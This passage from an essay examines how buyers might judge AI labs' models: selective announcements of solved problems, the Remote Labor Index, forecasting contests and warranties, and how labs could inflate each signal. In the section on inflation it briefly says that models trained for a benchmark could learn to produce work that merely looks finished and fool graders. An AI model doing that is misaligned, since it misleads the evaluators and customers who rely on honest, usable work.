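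Lean also can't show who found the proof. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic credited its paper to Claude alone and said its researchers had helped with the presentation. Human help is unlikely to explain a result that had eluded human experts for 47 years, but it would be a bigger concern with an easier problem.

The number of attempts matters more. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of a large group of open problems. If its lab tries ten of them, it has about a 10% chance of solving at least one. If it tries 200, the chance is 87%. A lab whose model is only a fifth as likely to solve each problem can reach about the same chance by trying 1,000. Both labs would announce one solved problem, and readers couldn't tell the two models apart. This differs from publishing the luckiest of many test scores because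 the problem really is solved, but readers would overestimate how often the model succeeds.

Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with a list of feats from prerelease testing, including two solved problems in black hole physics, three working electronic devices, and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours. Readers can't work out a success rate from a list like this, because they don't know what else the testers tried.

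A feat may also come from a model that is not for sale. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that an internal research version of Claude produced Anthropic's proof. The proof is good evidence of what Anthropic can build, but weaker evidence of what the Claude models on sale can do.

Labs also choose when to announce. OpenAI published its proof of VP ≠ VNP 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic published its own. The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, so OpenAI had probably finished most of the work before it saw Anthropic's. If Anthropic had waited a day, OpenAI would have looked like the leader. The proofs set both labs apart from any that tried and failed, but they don't show which of the two has the better model.

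Evaluators could fix part of this by choosing the problems in advance, as Epoch AI has done with its set of open mathematics problems. Everyone can then see how many remain unsolved, but a lab can still hide how many attempts it made and what they cost.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests models on projects that freelancers have completed for money. These projects are closer to what most customers want from a model than proving theorems, which an accountant doesn't need. Each of the 240 projects consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job, and the work that a professional delivered (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). The projects range from architecture and product design to video and data analysis. They took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and had a median price of $200. The developers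 published ten projects and keep the other 230 private.

Three trained evaluators compare the model's work with the professional's and judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned job. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the model's work passes by majority vote. The evaluators stand in for clients but have no money at stake. They spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each judgment, so they could miss a fault that a real client would discover a week later.

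Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work failed, so high agreement was likely even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree 94% of the time. Some models now pass far more often, so the agreement rate on their work would be a better test of the method.

| Results published | Model | Automation rate | Published by |
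|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | The benchmark's developers |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | The benchmark's developers |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic |

The published rates are all multiples of 1/240, so 41.3% means 99 of 240 projects. The ten public projects apparently count towards the score, although Mazeika and colleagues say only the private ones do. Those ten could add at most four points to a score. Opus 5.5 and Astra differ by only one project, which is no evidence that either is better. Fable 5.2's lead of 20 points over Opus 5.5 is nearly five times its standard error.

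Anthropic published the November figures in its launch table and doesn't state there who ran the models or graded their work. Scale's evaluators probably graded it, since they grade for the official leaderboard and most of the projects are private. Fable 5.2 ran at high effort and the other models at their highest setting, so the effort settings don't seem to have favoured Fable 5.2. The jump from Fable 5.1 is also plausible given other results in the table. Accuracy at reading charts, for example, rose from 44.8% to 73.4%, and many earlier failures on the RLI came from models that couldn't check their own visual work.

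Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better test conditions. The first agents could spend at most $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July, the developers allowed $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes other changes, including up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticises the work until it approves the result or the budget runs out. Rerunning a 2025 agent under these conditions would show how much of the rise they explain.

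A customer would also care about the cost of failures. If every project had used Fable 5's full $150 limit, each accepted one would have cost about $950, far more than a professional's median price of $200. Many runs presumably cost less than the limit, and Fable 5.2 succeeds more often.

The RLI also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, and results on other kinds of professional work are quite different. Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% of the tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 55 sub-industries, but only 9.2% of its attempts at the tax assignments in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*. The *DAYJOB* result is more relevant to an accountant.

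The method of judging matters too, because a model can earn most of the marks for a piece of work and still leave it unfit to use. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the marks, but none of the models in Hong's later test met the standard for an employee.

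### Questions nobody can answer yet

The questions in forecasting contests are about events that haven't happened, so no answers can leak. The Metaculus Cup is one such contest, open to people and machines. In September 2026, an AI system won it for the first time and another came second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

Metaculus, the forecasting website that runs the contest, also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson (2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they led by about 20 points. The team comparison is better evidence of general progress than the Cup, because one winner among many entrants may have been lucky.

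Neither result cleanly compares AI labs, because a bot's forecasts depend on its searches, its prompts and how it combines several answers, as well as on the underlying model. Two teams could use the same model and finish far apart. Forecasts also take time to score, and a lab may replace its model before the last question closes.

### Guarantees

A seller can also promise to pay if its product fails. Grossman's 1981 paper on disclosure covers such warranties too. They can work as signals because a good product fails less often, which means the same promise costs its producer less.

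Suppose the two bookkeeping labs each handle a million ledgers a year. The strong lab's model leaves 10% of them wrong and the weak lab's leaves 30%. As before, a lab gains $6 million if buyers believe it is strong. If both promise to pay $25 for every ledger left wrong, the strong lab pays $2.5 million and the weak lab $7.5 million, so the weak lab would do better to make no promise. Any payment between $20 and $60 per wrong ledger makes the promise worthwhile only for the strong lab.

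This guarantee has two advantages over a test score. Practice ledgers make it cheaper for the weak lab only if they reduce errors in customers' real books. And the strong lab's $2.5 million goes to customers harmed by the errors, whereas money spent on raising a score may benefit nobody.

AI labs mostly charge for use, so customers pay the same rate for wrong answers as for right ones. Fable 5.2, for example, costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. In 2025, the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic disclaimed any warranty of accuracy and generally capped liability at a year's fees. Microsoft went further on one risk in 2023, when it promised to defend business customers, and pay any damages, if someone sued them for copyright infringement over its Copilot assistant's output. That promise is evidence of Microsoft's confidence about copyright, but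 not of whether Copilot's answers are correct.

Companies that build products on the labs' models have been more willing to charge by result. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, launched its Fin agent in 2023 at $0.99 per resolved conversation. Sierra, a start-up in the same business, also charges for outcomes. Customer service suits this pricing because each conversation is cheap, there are thousands of them, and the seller can see how most of them end.

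The terms also show how weak such a guarantee can be. Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. Suppose out of 1,000 customers, Fin helps 600, passes 300 to a human, and frustrates 100 so much that they give up. Intercom would bill for 700 resolutions, and the employer would see a 70% success rate when the true rate was 60%.

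The amount at stake is also small. An employer that doesn't pay for a failed conversation saves 99 cents but may lose a customer. In the bookkeeping example, a refund of $1 per ledger would cost the strong lab $100,000 and the weak lab $300,000. Both would offer it because they have $6 million to gain, so buyers couldn't tell from the offer which lab was stronger.

A missing guarantee is also poor evidence of a bad model. A good lab could reasonably refuse to pay for errors, because it doesn't control how customers use its model and may be unable to prove whether an error came from the model or from the records the customer supplied. A weak start-up, though, might promise a large payment knowing it would go bankrupt before paying most of it.

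### Would these signals inflate too?

Benchmarks remain popular partly because they are fast to grade and their scores are easy to compare. Grading one model on the RLI takes about 137 hours of evaluators' time at the 2025 pace, while a program can grade 500 ledgers in minutes.

| Signal | Cost to fake | Speed | Coverage | Comparison between labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark | Often low | Hours or days | Usually one kind of task | Easy under equal conditions |
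| Solved open problem | Very high | Unpredictable | Very narrow | Hard, since labs choose different problems |
| Remote Labor Index | Fairly high | Slowed by manual grading | 23 categories of freelance work | Good if budgets match |
| Forecasting contest | High | Months | Events with a clear outcome | Blurred by differences between bots |
| Guarantee | High if the payment is large | Terms visible at once, failures only later | Whatever the contract includes | Hard, since terms differ |

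If labs competed mainly on solving open problems, they would have a reason to look for problems that sound important but that few people have tried. The count of solved problems could then rise much faster than their models' mathematical ability. A proof of VP ≠ VNP is a strong signal partly because so many experts had already failed to find one, and few such problems remain.

A lab could prepare a model for the RLI by training it on similar projects. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work, so 10,000 similar projects would cost about $410,000. Because the projects are varied, much of that training would probably build useful skill, but a model could also learn to produce work that merely looks finished. For a project that required a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator,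 but the 3D model it built was crude and malformed.

Human evaluators are a partial defence against this. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so replacing human evaluators with it would save money and preserve most of the ranking, but it would badly exaggerate how much work the models can do.

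In a forecasting contest, rewarding only the winner encourages overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, and the penalty is the square of the error. Reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.21, and reporting 90% gives 0.25, so honesty is better on average. But a forecaster who reports 90% beats the honest one whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. A lab seeking a headline could enter several overconfident bots and publicise the one that won. Judging each lab by the average score of all its entries would remove most of that incentive.

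Labs would inflate guarantees through the contract terms. A lab could advertise a large payment for every uncorrected error, then exclude handwritten records, require claims within a week, or let its own staff decide what counts as an error. Buyers would have to compare contracts instead of scores. The share of its ledgers on which a lab has paid out would be harder to manipulate than the advertised amount, but only if customers can report errors easily and someone outside the lab checks the claims.
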